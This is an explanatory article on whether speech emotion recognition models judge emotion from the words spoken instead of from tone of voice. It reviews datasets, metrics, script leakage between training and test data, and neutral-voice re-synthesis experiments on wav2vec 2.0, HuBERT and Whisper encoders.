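# Shortcut learning in speech emotion recognition: models that read the words instead of the tone of voice

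## What is speech emotion recognition, and what would count as reading the words?

A speaker can say "My sister is coming on Friday" with delight or with dread, and the lexical content, meaning the words as a transcript would show them, would be the same. The difference would lie in the tone of voice, which consists of prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing) and voice quality, such as breathiness or roughness. Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the branch of machine learning that tries to tell such recordings apart by assigning each one an emotion category or a score. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, lists customer service, voice assistants and mental health monitoring among its uses.

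Most sentences are less neutral than that one. Somebody who says "this is the worst day of my life" usually sounds unhappy too, so a system that recognised the words could give the right answer with little help from the voice. Many current systems appear to rely at least partly on the words, but it is hard to establish how much, because in most recordings the words and the voice convey the same emotion.

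Some systems choose one label from a fixed list, such as angry, happy, sad or neutral. Others return scores on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control). The scales can separate states that share a label. Li gives the example of hot and cold anger, which are both unpleasant and dominant but are at opposite ends of the arousal scale.

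Human annotators supply the correct answers for training and testing models. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of English-language podcast clips used often in this research, at least five people label each clip with an emotion category and rate it from 1 to 7 on each of the three scales. The majority vote and the average ratings become the correct answers. The annotators hear the words along with the voice, so their answers don't measure tone alone.

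### From recording to score

*Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical dedicated classifier. It is built around a pretrained speech encoder, a network already trained on a large amount of speech for another purpose, whose internal representations can be reused for other tasks. The encoder is a large version of wav2vec 2.0, and the classifier works in the following steps.

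1. The recording enters as a raw waveform. A stack of convolutional layers, which scan the signal in short windows, turns it into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). By the figures in Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), *wav2vec 2.0*, each window covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts about every 20.
2. A Transformer, a type of network in which every position in a sequence can draw on every other, recalculates each vector in the light of the whole clip. Four seconds of speech yield nearly 200 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
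3. Pooling averages those vectors over time into a single one.
4. A small output layer, the "head", converts the 1,024 averages into three scores for arousal, valence and dominance. A system for categories would have one output per emotion and pick the highest.

The encoder was pre-trained on 63,000 hours of speech without emotion labels, while the emotional training data came to roughly 84 hours. Developers can freeze the encoder and train only the head, or they can fine-tune, which means using the emotion labels to adjust the Transformer layers as well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built both versions and found that they responded to words very differently.

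Earlier systems gave a classifier a hand-designed list of acoustic measurements, such as average pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. These measurements contain very little information about which words somebody spoke, so the classifier had less opportunity to read the words than one that uses a pretrained encoder, which passes on far more of the signal.

Audio language models also start with a speech encoder, but it passes its vectors to a large language model, which answers in text a question such as "Is this speaker angry, happy, sad or neutral?" These systems need no emotion head, and the component that produces the answer comes from a technology built on written text. Results for one kind of system do not carry over to the other. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller,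 2025) compared 43 audio models but left out audio language models because few existed at the time of its experiments.

### Encoders with and without transcripts

Three commonly used encoders learn by self-supervision, which means the training task comes from the audio itself and needs no human labels. Pretraining for wav2vec 2.0 masks about half of the time steps in a clip, and for each masked step the model must pick the correct sound unit from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones. The wrong units come from other moments in the same recording, so all the candidates share any steady quality of the speaker's voice, and that quality doesn't help the model choose.

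Li describes HuBERT as having a similar architecture but a different training target. An algorithm first sorts short stretches of speech into clusters, and the network learns to predict the cluster of each masked stretch. After a first round of training, the developers cluster the network's own representations and train again on the improved targets. WavLM uses the same scheme but mixes background noise and overlapping speech into the input, so the network has to predict the right cluster despite them. None of the three models uses transcripts in pretraining.

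Whisper, OpenAI's system for automatic speech recognition (ASR, converting speech into text), learned from transcripts from the start. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on 680,000 hours of internet audio with accompanying text. An encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text, and SER developers usually keep only the encoder. Training favoured whatever information in the encoder helped to produce the right text. It encouraged the encoder to preserve tone of voice only indirectly, for example because the transcripts included punctuation, and a question mark or an exclamation mark can depend on intonation.

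Baevski and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on transcribed audiobooks to make a speech recogniser, and both the plain and fine-tuned versions go by the same name. A result for "wav2vec 2.0" is therefore little help in judging whether the model reads the words unless we know which version was tested. Li tests three versions separately: the plain model, one fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech and one fine-tuned on 960 hours.

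### How researchers score the systems

Accuracy is the share of clips for which the system gives the right category. It can make a poor system look good when one category is common. Suppose a test set has 100 clips, of which 60 are neutral, 20 happy, 10 angry and 10 sad. A program that answers "neutral" every time, without processing any sound, has an accuracy of 60%, which is called the majority baseline. Picking one of the four categories at random for each clip would average 25%, which is called the chance level.

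Two other measures give the same useless program a lower score. Unweighted average recall is the share of correct answers within each category, averaged across the four categories, so the program scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = .25. In the 2025 comparison by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, ten of the 43 models scored exactly .250 on four-way MSP-Podcast before any tuning, which is the score a model would get by giving every clip the same label.

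Weighted F1 combines precision (for neutral, the share of clips the system labels neutral that are neutral) and recall (the share of neutral clips that it labels neutral). F1 for a category is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and weighted F1 averages these scores across categories, weighted by category size. The always-neutral program has a precision of .6 and a recall of 1 for neutral, so its F1 is .75 for neutral, 0 for the other categories and .45 overall. The same program can therefore score .60, .45 or .25 depending on the metric, so a score means little without its baseline. The term "unweighted accuracy" is also ambiguous, because Li defines it as the overall share of correct answers, while many other papers use it for unweighted average recall.

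For scores on a scale the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which runs from -1 to 1:

CCC = 2 r sx sy / (sx² + sy² + (mx − my)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the true scores x and the predicted scores y, sx and sy are their standard deviations, and mx and my are their means. Suppose five clips have true valence 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a system predicts 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The predictions increase linearly with the true scores, so r = 1. But they are spread half as widely as the true scores (standard deviation 0.71 against 1.41) and average one point too high (5 against 4). The CCC is 2 × 1 × 1.41 × 0.71 / (2 + 0.5 + 1), or about .57. A system that returned nearly the same score for every clip would have a CCC close to 0, however well it ordered them.

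### Shortcuts in general and the lexical one

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

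Shortcuts are hard to notice because of how models are usually tested. Researchers split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in the training set also appears in the test set. A model that relies on position then scores the same as one that relies on shape, and researchers can tell them apart only with data in which the regularity doesn't hold.

In SER, the words correspond to position in the stars-and-moons example, and the tone corresponds to shape. A lexical shortcut is a rule that predicts the emotion of the voice from the words, and it works only when the words and the voice convey the same emotion. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" solution is in the eye of the beholder. This matters more in SER than in their example, because someone who wants to know how a caller feels may find the words useful.

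### Present, used, harmful

A model's representations can contain word information that the model doesn't use to judge emotion, and a model can use word information without this causing errors. Discussions of the lexical shortcut often conflate containing the information, using it, and making errors because of it.

Presence is the easiest to show. Researchers train a linear probe, a deliberately simple model, to predict some property of the recording from the encoder's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors hold that information in an accessible form. The method works for the voice as well as for words. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues probed seven encoders for their 2025 comparison, the best-performing one gave a correlation of .959 for a clip's average pitch but only .237 for how much the pitch varied (they had averaged the vectors over time first, which may account for some of the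 gap). For words, speech recognition provides more direct evidence. Baevski and colleagues used ten minutes of transcribed speech to turn wav2vec 2.0 into a recogniser that got 4.8% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings, with a separate language model helping to choose plausible word sequences. Ten minutes is far too little to learn English speech from nothing, so the encoder must already have held most of what was needed.

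But a probe is a separate model trained for a different task, so its success doesn't show what the emotion head does with the same vectors. If a text-only system can guess the emotions in a dataset, that shows only that the words would be useful. To establish that a model uses the words, researchers have to change them while holding the voice constant, or the reverse, and check whether the output changes.

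In a 2022 study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues automatically transcribed MSP-Podcast and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in an emotionally neutral voice, so that any emotion left was in the words.

| System | Valence CCC, original speech | Valence CCC, neutral synthetic speech | Arousal CCC, original speech | Arousal CCC, neutral synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | .634 | .386 | .745 | .041 |
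| Frozen encoder | .592 | .015 | .696 | .014 |

The fine-tuned system kept a good part of its valence score when the speech had no emotional tone, which is strong evidence that it uses words for valence. If anything, the test understates the effect, because the automatic transcripts got about a third of the words wrong. There is no sign that the system uses words for arousal. The frozen system started from the same encoder, with the same word information inside, but its valence score collapsed, which strongly suggests that it did not use that information. A CCC can be near zero even when the predictions are in the correct order, if they bunch together. However, the same team also had the synthesiser speak single words such as "dreadful" and "excellent", and the frozen system's valence scores showed no statistically significant response to their sentiment.

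On ordinary clips the words usually suggest the right emotion, and the fine-tuned system had the better valence score of the two, so none of this yet shows harm. Errors from relying on the words can show up only on incongruent clips, where the tone label (the emotion the voice expresses) differs from the word label (the emotion the words alone suggest). Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *When Tone and Words Disagree*, report that both dedicated classifiers and audio language models perform worse on such clips. They attribute this to a bias towards the meaning of the words, or to representations that don't separate words from tone.

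A fall in accuracy is only weak evidence that a system relies on the words, though, because clips with conflicting cues may be harder to judge, for instance if the actors expressed the emotion less clearly. The pattern of errors is better evidence. With four categories, one of the three wrong answers matches the words, so errors with no particular cause would match them about a third of the time. If most of a system's errors on cheerful words in a sad voice are "happy", the words are the likely cause. A matched recording, in which the same speaker uses the same sad voice for neutral words, gives stronger evidence. If the system classifies that recording correctly, the voice was clear enough and the cheerful words caused the error.

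## How much emotion do the words of the standard datasets give away?

A model can learn the lexical shortcut only if the words in its training data help predict the labels, and that depends on how researchers built the dataset. In some datasets, actors speak the same few sentences in every emotion, so the words are no help. In others, people say different things when angry than when happy, and a model given only the transcripts can get more than half of the labels right.

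### Datasets with fixed sentences

For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) had 24 actors say "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight emotional states, including calm and neutral. Both sentences have seven syllables, and their words are about equally common and familiar. For *Toronto emotional speech set (TESS)*, Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller (2010) recorded two actresses saying "Say the word" followed by one of 200 words. The German dataset EmoDB has ten everyday sentences, which Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues (2005) describe in *A database of German emotional speech* as interpretable in all of the dataset's emotions. The largest of the four datasets is CREMA-D, which Cao, Cooper and colleagues present in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*.

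| Dataset | Speakers | What they say | Emotions | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS (speech only) | 24 | 2 sentences | 8 | 1,440 |
| TESS | 2 | 1 phrase with 200 different last words | 7 | 2,800 |
| EmoDB | 10 | 10 sentences | 7 | about 800 recorded, 535 in common use |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 12 sentences | 6 | 7,442 |

In RAVDESS and CREMA-D, actors speak every sentence in every emotion, so the transcript doesn't show which emotion the actor intended. Li chose RAVDESS for this reason when analyzing wav2vec 2.0, and *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) notes the same property in CREMA-D, which it uses to retrain an audio model.

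A fixed list of sentences doesn't by itself stop the words from giving away the emotion. The eNTERFACE'05 dataset, which Livingstone and Russo also describe, has five different sentences for each of its six emotions, so the sentence alone identifies the emotion. EmoDB may have a milder form of this problem. The version in common use leaves out clips that fewer than 80% of raters agreed on. *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) has now restored them. The older version has 535 clips, according to *FedEmoNet*. With about a third of the recordings missing, some sentences may be more common in some emotions than in others.

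The choice of label matters too. CREMA-D includes both the emotion each actor intended and the emotions that raters perceived, and the two often differ. *CHUCKLE* (2025) reports that raters who had only the audio matched the intended emotion 41.6% of the time, ranging from 95.7% for neutral clips to 16.4% for sad ones. The words can't predict the intended emotion, but they could influence the audio-only ratings, because the raters heard the sentences. If one of the 12 sentences has slightly gloomy wording, it could push the ratings towards sadness regardless of the actor's tone of voice. Some researchers train on these ratings, as *EMO-Debias* (2025) does.

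### Datasets of conversation

IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of dialogue by ten actors working in five pairs. Each pair performed scripts with clear emotional content and improvised scenes designed to evoke particular emotions. MELD consists of short utterances from the television comedy *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Version 1.12 of MSP-Podcast has 324 hours of speech from 3,513 speakers, according to *EMO-Debias*.

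Nobody balanced the words across emotions in these datasets, so angry clips tend to contain complaints and happy clips tend to contain good news. The annotators also heard the words. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes how IEMOCAP's raters watched each clip and picked from a list of emotions, so their labels reflect the words and the face as well as the voice. If a rater hears "I can't believe she's gone" in a flat voice and chooses "sad" because of the words, a text-only model that answers "sad" will count as correct.

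A text-only model may score high on these datasets because speakers sound the way their words suggest, or because the annotators let the words influence their judgement of the voice. Text-only scores can't distinguish these explanations, because that would require labels from people who couldn't understand the words.

MSP-IMPROV is a compromise between the two designs. Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017), in *MSP-IMPROV*, wanted to control the words but keep the delivery natural, so they had 12 actors speak 15 target sentences within two-person scenes. *Two-stage dimensional emotion recognition by fusing predictions of acoustic and text networks* (2022) reports a mean concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of only .136 for one text network, probably on this dataset.

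### A text-only classifier on two toy datasets

Suppose two datasets have 80 clips each, 20 for each of four emotions. In dataset A, ten actors each say the same two sentences once in every emotion. Dataset B consists of conversations, and its transcripts fall into four groups.

| | Angry | Happy | Sad | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset A:** "The box is on the table" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
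| **Dataset A:** "The train leaves at six" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Dataset B:** complaints | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Dataset B:** good news | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| **Dataset B:** losses | 3 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| **Dataset B:** small talk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

A text-only classifier does best by giving each kind of text its most common label. In dataset A, all four labels are equally common for both sentences, so any choice is right for 10 of 40 clips, or 25%, which is chance level. In dataset B, the classifier labels complaints "angry", good news "happy" and so on, and gets 44 of 80 clips right, or 55%. Its unweighted average recall is also 55%, because it correctly labels 11 of the 20 clips in each category.

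The text-only classifier scores 55% on dataset B, and all 36 of its errors are on incongruent clips. A model that judged only by the voice might get the same score, but it would probably get different clips right.

### Scripts that repeat across speakers

In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) predicted emotion from text alone for 5,502 IEMOCAP utterances in four categories (angry, happy, sad and neutral). They converted each transcript into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors. The unweighted average recall was .61 for both human and Whisper transcripts. Speech-based systems from other publications scored between .67 and .71.

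Pešán and colleagues also tried a method that ignores an utterance's wording and predicts the most common emotion in the script or improvised scenario it came from. This method scored .62. A text model could therefore get most or all of its score by working out which script or scenario each utterance came from.

IEMOCAP makes it easy to predict emotion from the words because every pair of actors performed from the same set of scripts. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (2023) describes the two usual ways of keeping test speakers out of the training data, which are to hold out one pair of actors or one actor. Both guarantee that the test voices are new, but most of the test lines still appear in the training data. Suppose one script contains the line "You never told me you were leaving", and four pairs of actors delivered it angrily in the training data. When the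 fifth pair performs the scene in the test, a text model can repeat the label it learned for that line. Some researchers split by dialogue, as *GatedxLSTM* (2025) does to prevent leakage. This keeps the lines of one conversation together, but the training data can still contain another pair's performance of the same script.

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, measured the effect by dividing IEMOCAP into training and test data in three ways: at random, by speaker, and by speaker and script together. Their text-only systems scored clearly higher with the first two divisions than with the third, where the test scripts didn't appear in the training data. The third division also left less training data, but that probably didn't cause the drop, because the audio system scored about the same with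 and without the script restriction.

When tested on new speakers and new scripts, a classifier based on BERT, a language model for written text, had an average recall of 55.2%. This is lower than the .61 in *Beyond the Labels*, as expected if repeated scripts inflate the text-only score. However, the text models differed, and Pešán and colleagues don't say whether their test data repeated scripts from the training data. The 55.2% is still more than twice the chance level. Part of text models' performance on IEMOCAP comes from memorised lines, and the rest seems to come from wording that suggests an emotion in any script.

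Pepino and colleagues ran the same systems on MSP-Podcast, using automatic transcripts and test speakers who weren't in the training data.

| Average recall | IEMOCAP, new speakers and scripts | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 56.0% | 45.7% |
| Text only (BERT) | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| Best combination of both | 65.1% | 59.1% |

Text did better than audio on real podcasts, where repeated scripts can't explain the result. The audio system was a small network using hand-designed measurements, and a pretrained encoder would be a stronger comparison. Systems that combined text and audio beat both single-input systems by about eight points or more, so the voice contained useful information that the words lacked.

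### Audio systems can memorise sentences too

A text model obviously benefits when a line it is tested on was also in its training data. A model that works from sound may benefit too, though this is less obvious. The best evidence for it in *Beyond the Labels* comes from CLSE (Cognitive Load with Speech and EGG), a dataset about mental load rather than emotion. Participants spoke sentences and judged whether they made sense while also memorising letters. The model's task is to classify the speaker's mental load as low, medium or high, so chance-level average recall is .33.

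CLSE comes without transcripts, so Pešán and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test sentences as follows.

1. They transcribed the 1,800 recordings with Whisper and converted each transcript into a sentence embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped recordings with similar embeddings. After some correction by hand there were 81 groups, one for each distinct sentence.
3. For each sentence they found the most common load label in the training data.
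4. They gave that label to every recording of the sentence in the validation and test data. No machine learning took place in this step.

This lookup table had an average recall of .79 on the validation data and .57 on the test data. The sentences have no evident connection with mental load, so the table's recall came from how the designers happened to pair sentences with conditions. Pešán and colleagues then redistributed the recordings so that no sentence appeared in both training and test data.

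| Average recall on test data | Original division | No shared sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | .57 | .33 |
| 2014 challenge winner, rebuilt | .64 | .51 |
| Classifier using HuBERT | .74 | .52 |

The lookup table was bound to fall to chance, because it has no entry for a new sentence. HuBERT's advantage over chance shrank from .41 to .19, so over half of it seems to have depended on familiar sentences. The scores fell even though the new split put the same speakers in the training and test data, which would normally make the task easier. Both systems that process sound still stayed well above chance, so they had also learned something that carries over to new sentences.

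Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found a similar drop for emotion. Their Japanese dataset has 100 speakers and 200 sentences, and each sentence belongs to only one of four emotions. They trained a small network on statistics of hand-designed acoustic measurements, always with 14,400 training clips and 400 test clips.

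| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random clips | 89.4% |
| New speakers | 86.6% |
| New sentences | 62.4% |
| New speakers and new sentences | 70.7% |

The system's score fell by about three points on new speakers and by 27 on new sentences. The measurements included the sound's spectrum, which changes with the vowels and consonants, and the spectrum was apparently enough to tell 200 known sentences apart.

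Oddly, new sentences alone were harder than new sentences and new speakers together, and Atmaja and Sasou don't have a tested explanation. The reason may be the small test set. Each sentence was recorded 100 times, so the 400 clips contain only four new sentences, and a couple of unusual ones could have lowered the score a lot.

The audio system of Pepino and colleagues, by contrast, performed almost as well on IEMOCAP when the scripts were new. An IEMOCAP script contains many lines, and each line recurs only a few times, so an audio system has less chance to memorise them than in CLSE or the Japanese dataset. A pretrained encoder might still memorise them. Pešán and colleagues didn't remove the overlap from IEMOCAP, so their results there show that the words are useful, but not how much a speech model such as HuBERT uses them.

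### Words against audio on MELD

In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) used a more modern audio system to compare text with audio. The audio system passed each clip through a frozen wav2vec 2.0 model with two billion parameters, averaged the vectors over time and trained a small classifier on the result. The text system transcribed the clip with Whisper, turned the transcript into vectors with the frozen language model DeBERTa and predicted the emotion with a classifier of the same design. On MELD's test data, the text system had a weighted F1 of 51.5% and the audio system 49.3%. The best earlier audio system in the comparison had 48.9%.

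The 2.2-point gap is too small to establish that words predict emotion better than sound. Combei reports no error bars, repeated runs or majority baseline, and fine-tuning the audio model might have closed the gap. The 49.3% is also not a score for tone of voice alone, because a wav2vec 2.0 model's vectors also contain information about the words.

But the comparison also handicapped the text system by using Whisper's transcripts. With MELD's manual transcripts, the system's weighted F1 rose to 60.9%, although Combei doesn't state which part of the dataset this figure refers to. If the figure is comparable with the others, recognition errors were obscuring much of the emotional information in the words. Combei adds that the text method wouldn't work on RAVDESS, where the same sentence has many different labels. The paper reports no test of this, but it follows from the dataset's design.

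### Why the link between words and voice can still be weak

Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*. To find out whether a speech synthesiser could infer from a text how it should sound, they had eight language models rate transcripts for valence, arousal and dominance, then correlated the ratings with the emotion in the matching audio.

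They first checked that the models could judge emotion in text at all, using 120 written descriptions of emotional situations. The correlation with human ratings of valence was between .87 and .97 for all eight models. The correlations for speech were much lower, especially for arousal and dominance. The table shows the highest correlation that any of the eight models achieved.

| Speech | Source of the emotion scores | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
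|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast (162 clips) | Human annotators | .60 | .31 | .09 |
| MSP-Podcast (162 clips) | wav2vec 2.0 model | .63 | .38 | .12 |
| Audiobooks (115 clips) | wav2vec 2.0 model | .79 | .44 | .20 |
| TED talks (148 clips) | wav2vec 2.0 model | .69 | .30 | .29 |

The row with human labels is the most trustworthy. The audiobooks and talks had no human labels, so Lindevelt and colleagues used the predictions of a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast as ground truth. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had shown that a model of this type uses the words to predict valence. Some of the agreement between text and audio may therefore come from both models using the same words, and the .79 for audiobooks is probably too high as a measure of how well the words match the voice. A second audio model, based on WavLM, gave .70, but its training data also came from MSP-Podcast.

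The samples are small. With 162 clips, a correlation of .60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .50 to .69. Giving the language models the surrounding text didn't help with valence, and for the audiobooks the highest correlation fell from .79 to .70.

These results are compatible with the good text-only scores on IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, because a moderate correlation is enough for a classifier to score well above chance. If the text rating and the true valence are jointly normal with correlation r, the probability that both are on the same side of their averages is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = .6 this is about 70%, against 50% for guessing. A system that distinguished pleasant from unpleasant speech with 70% accuracy would look useful on a benchmark, but a synthesiser that chose the wrong tone for three sentences out of ten would be unpleasant to listen to.

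A text classifier has another advantage over the language models in this study because it is trained on the dataset's labels and they were not. It can learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as the typical emotion of a scene in IEMOCAP. Many emotion categories also differ in valence, so a classifier can separate happy clips from sad or angry ones without information about how excited the speaker sounds.

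For arousal, where the correlation is .31, the same formula gives only about 60%, so the words are much less useful. Training on such data therefore strongly favors using the words to predict valence but only weakly favors using them for arousal, which fits the results of the test with neutral synthetic speech.

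## How do models pretrained for speech recognition come to use the words?

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT never receive transcripts in pretraining, yet emotion classifiers built on them can use the words. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence. The team fine-tuned several versions of both encoders on MSP-Podcast. The best models were no better at arousal and dominance than an earlier system without Transformer layers, but their valence CCC was .638, compared with .377 for that system.

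Until then, scores this high had required text. A system that combined audio with BERT's representation of the transcript had reached .683, so the new models might have been getting similar information from the audio. To find out, Wagner and colleagues had Google's speech synthesiser read the manual transcripts of some clips in a neutral voice. The fine-tuned models kept a large part of their valence score on this speech, but not of their arousal or dominance scores.

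### Re-speaking the test set in a neutral voice

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, largely the same team, used open-source tools for their later re-synthesis test, which covered all 12,902 test clips, about 21 hours of speech from 60 people. The synthesiser had not been trained to express emotion, so its intonation varied with sentence structure but on average conveyed no emotion.

On this speech, a faulty transcript read in a flat voice, the fine-tuned system's arousal and dominance scores fell almost to zero (dominance fell from .635 to .048). Its valence CCC was still .386, slightly better than the .377 that the earlier system reached with the real recordings.

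The frozen system's valence score collapsed on the synthetic speech. Its published scores on the original recordings are .592 for valence and .400 for dominance, but the two may have been swapped by mistake. As published, they would mean that fine-tuning improved valence by just .042, yet Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe fine-tuning as crucial for state-of-the-art valence scores. If the scores were swapped, the frozen system's valence score was .400, close to that of the earlier system, and the words could account for much of what fine-tuning added. If the table is correct, the frozen system comes close to the fine-tuned system's valence score without the words, and using them adds little on ordinary recordings.

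### Template sentences and negation

The re-spoken podcasts show that the fine-tuned system uses words, but not which ones. To find out, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used CheckList, a toolkit that tests language models on sentences made from templates. Its existing templates produced sentences about air travel, such as "That was a dreadful flight", with "dreadful" replaced by "commercial" for a neutral version or "excellent" for a positive one. The same synthesiser spoke the sentences, and the fine-tuned system rated their valence from 0 to 1.

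| Average predicted valence | Negative word | Neutral word | Positive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | .412 | .509 | .588 |
| Word in a sentence | .395 | .565 | .692 |
| Word in a negated sentence | .372 | .450 | .509 |

In the first two rows, the predictions followed the sentiment of the words. The differences between negative and positive words on their own, and between negative and neutral words in a sentence, were statistically significant, but not every step was. Adding "really" or "somewhat" had no significant effect. Arousal and dominance showed no large or significant differences in any of these tests.

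The results in the third row make less sense. Negating "dreadful" should make a sentence more positive, but the average predicted valence fell slightly. It also fell for neutral and positive words, significantly so for neutral ones. A lower valence is right for "not an excellent flight", but there is little reason to predict one for "not a commercial flight".

In the training data, MSP-Podcast, clips with more negations tend to have lower valence ratings. The correlation is only -.142, so negations account for about 2% of the variation in valence, and they barely correlate with arousal (.033). Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that the system learned this weak pattern and applied it to every negation. On the real test recordings, it also tended to rate valence too low when a clip contained more negations (the correlation between their number and the error was .132). A speaker who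 says "no problem, don't worry about it" could therefore get a lower valence score than the meaning of the words justifies.

The fine-tuned system seems to respond to individual words and to how often they occur in unpleasant clips, with little sign that it uses the meaning of whole sentences. These results come from one model and one synthesiser, and the effect of negation on real speech is small.

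### Why fine-tuning mattered

The frozen encoder contains word information too, so the question is why the emotion head couldn't use it.

Part of the answer may be which layers hold linguistic information. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that probed wav2vec 2.0 layer by layer. In the base version, which has 12 Transformer layers, Shah and colleagues found acoustic information mainly in the early layers and linguistic information in the middle and later ones. Pasad and colleagues found a similar progression in the 24-layer large version, except that the last layers return to acoustic information. This fits the pretraining task, in which the last layer's output is used to identify the masked piece of sound. Pasad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for speech recognition removes this return to acoustic information.

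The emotion head receives only the last layer's output. In a frozen large encoder, linguistic information is less prominent in that output than in the middle layers. Fine-tuning can change the later layers so that they pass on more of what the middle layers contain.

The form of the information is probably a second obstacle. The head averages the vectors over the clip and then computes a weighted sum, so it can use the word "dreadful" only if that word shifts the average in a direction that means "unpleasant". Pretraining is unlikely to produce such a direction, since "dreadful", "awful" and "cancer" don't sound alike. But because all three words occur in clips with low valence ratings, fine-tuning can adjust the Transformer layers until each word shifts the vectors in the same direction, and this shift remains after averaging.

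Both explanations fit the results, and the re-synthesis test can't distinguish between them. Training a head on a frozen middle layer would help. If the head responded to the words, the main problem would be location; otherwise, it would be form.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues probed every layer before and after fine-tuning, using small networks that predicted 20 properties of each clip. Most properties were about as easy to predict as before. The largest changes were for negations, where the prediction error fell by 70%, and for the duration of the clip, where it rose by 150%. In layers 8 to 20, the number of different words and the variety of vocabulary also became harder to predict. Fine-tuning therefore made negations, which correlate with valence, much easier to read from the encoder, but didn't make it better at representing language in general. It also discarded features such as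 duration that probably don't help to predict the ratings.

Fine-tuning an encoder on transcripts first doesn't seem to help it recognize emotion. Wagner and colleagues collected published IEMOCAP results for six systems, some with this extra step and some without. All six had their Transformer layers fine-tuned on emotion labels and were tested on new speakers.

| Encoder | Recall without speech recognition training | Recall with it |
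|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 71.0% | 69.1% |
| HuBERT large | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Training on transcripts did not raise these scores, as it should have if a lack of word information was limiting them. Emotion labels may be enough for a model to learn which words are useful, or recognition training may add information about words but remove information about tone. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

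### What is known about Whisper

Whisper's training on transcripts put much more pressure on its encoder to represent words. *ASR-based Features for Emotion Recognition* (2018) had already used the internal activations of a speech-to-text network to estimate arousal and valence.

The layer-by-layer results for wav2vec 2.0 don't apply to Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0's last layers return to encoding acoustics because its pretraining task is about sound, whereas Whisper's last encoder layer feeds a decoder that produces text. The words are probably easier to extract from that layer, as they are in versions of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for speech recognition, but this is an inference from Whisper's training task.

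*EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest negative claim about Whisper, that its unmodified encoders fail to capture emotion. The paper cites two earlier papers and its own linear probes, but it gives no scores for the probes, so it is unclear whether the encoders did slightly better than chance or no better at all. Its 40 emotion categories are also unusually fine and include bitterness, contemplation and emotional numbness. Even raters with psychology degrees agreed poorly on them (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 for perfect agreement, was .14). A probe could fail on this task and still tell angry speech from sad speech.

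The team then adapted the small version of Whisper to emotion.

1. They collected more than 4,500 hours of synthetic speech, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model acted out emotional texts, and about 4,500 hours of speech from online videos.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio, scored every clip for all 40 emotions.
3. They turned the scores into written descriptions of how the speaker sounds, had Gemini paraphrase them for variety, and trained Whisper to produce these descriptions from the audio.
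4. They froze the adapted encoder and trained 40 separate heads, one per emotion, to predict Gemini's scores.

The larger version of the resulting system had a correlation of .421 with the human ratings, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro (.416), the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Whisper's architecture can therefore support emotion recognition after enough further training.

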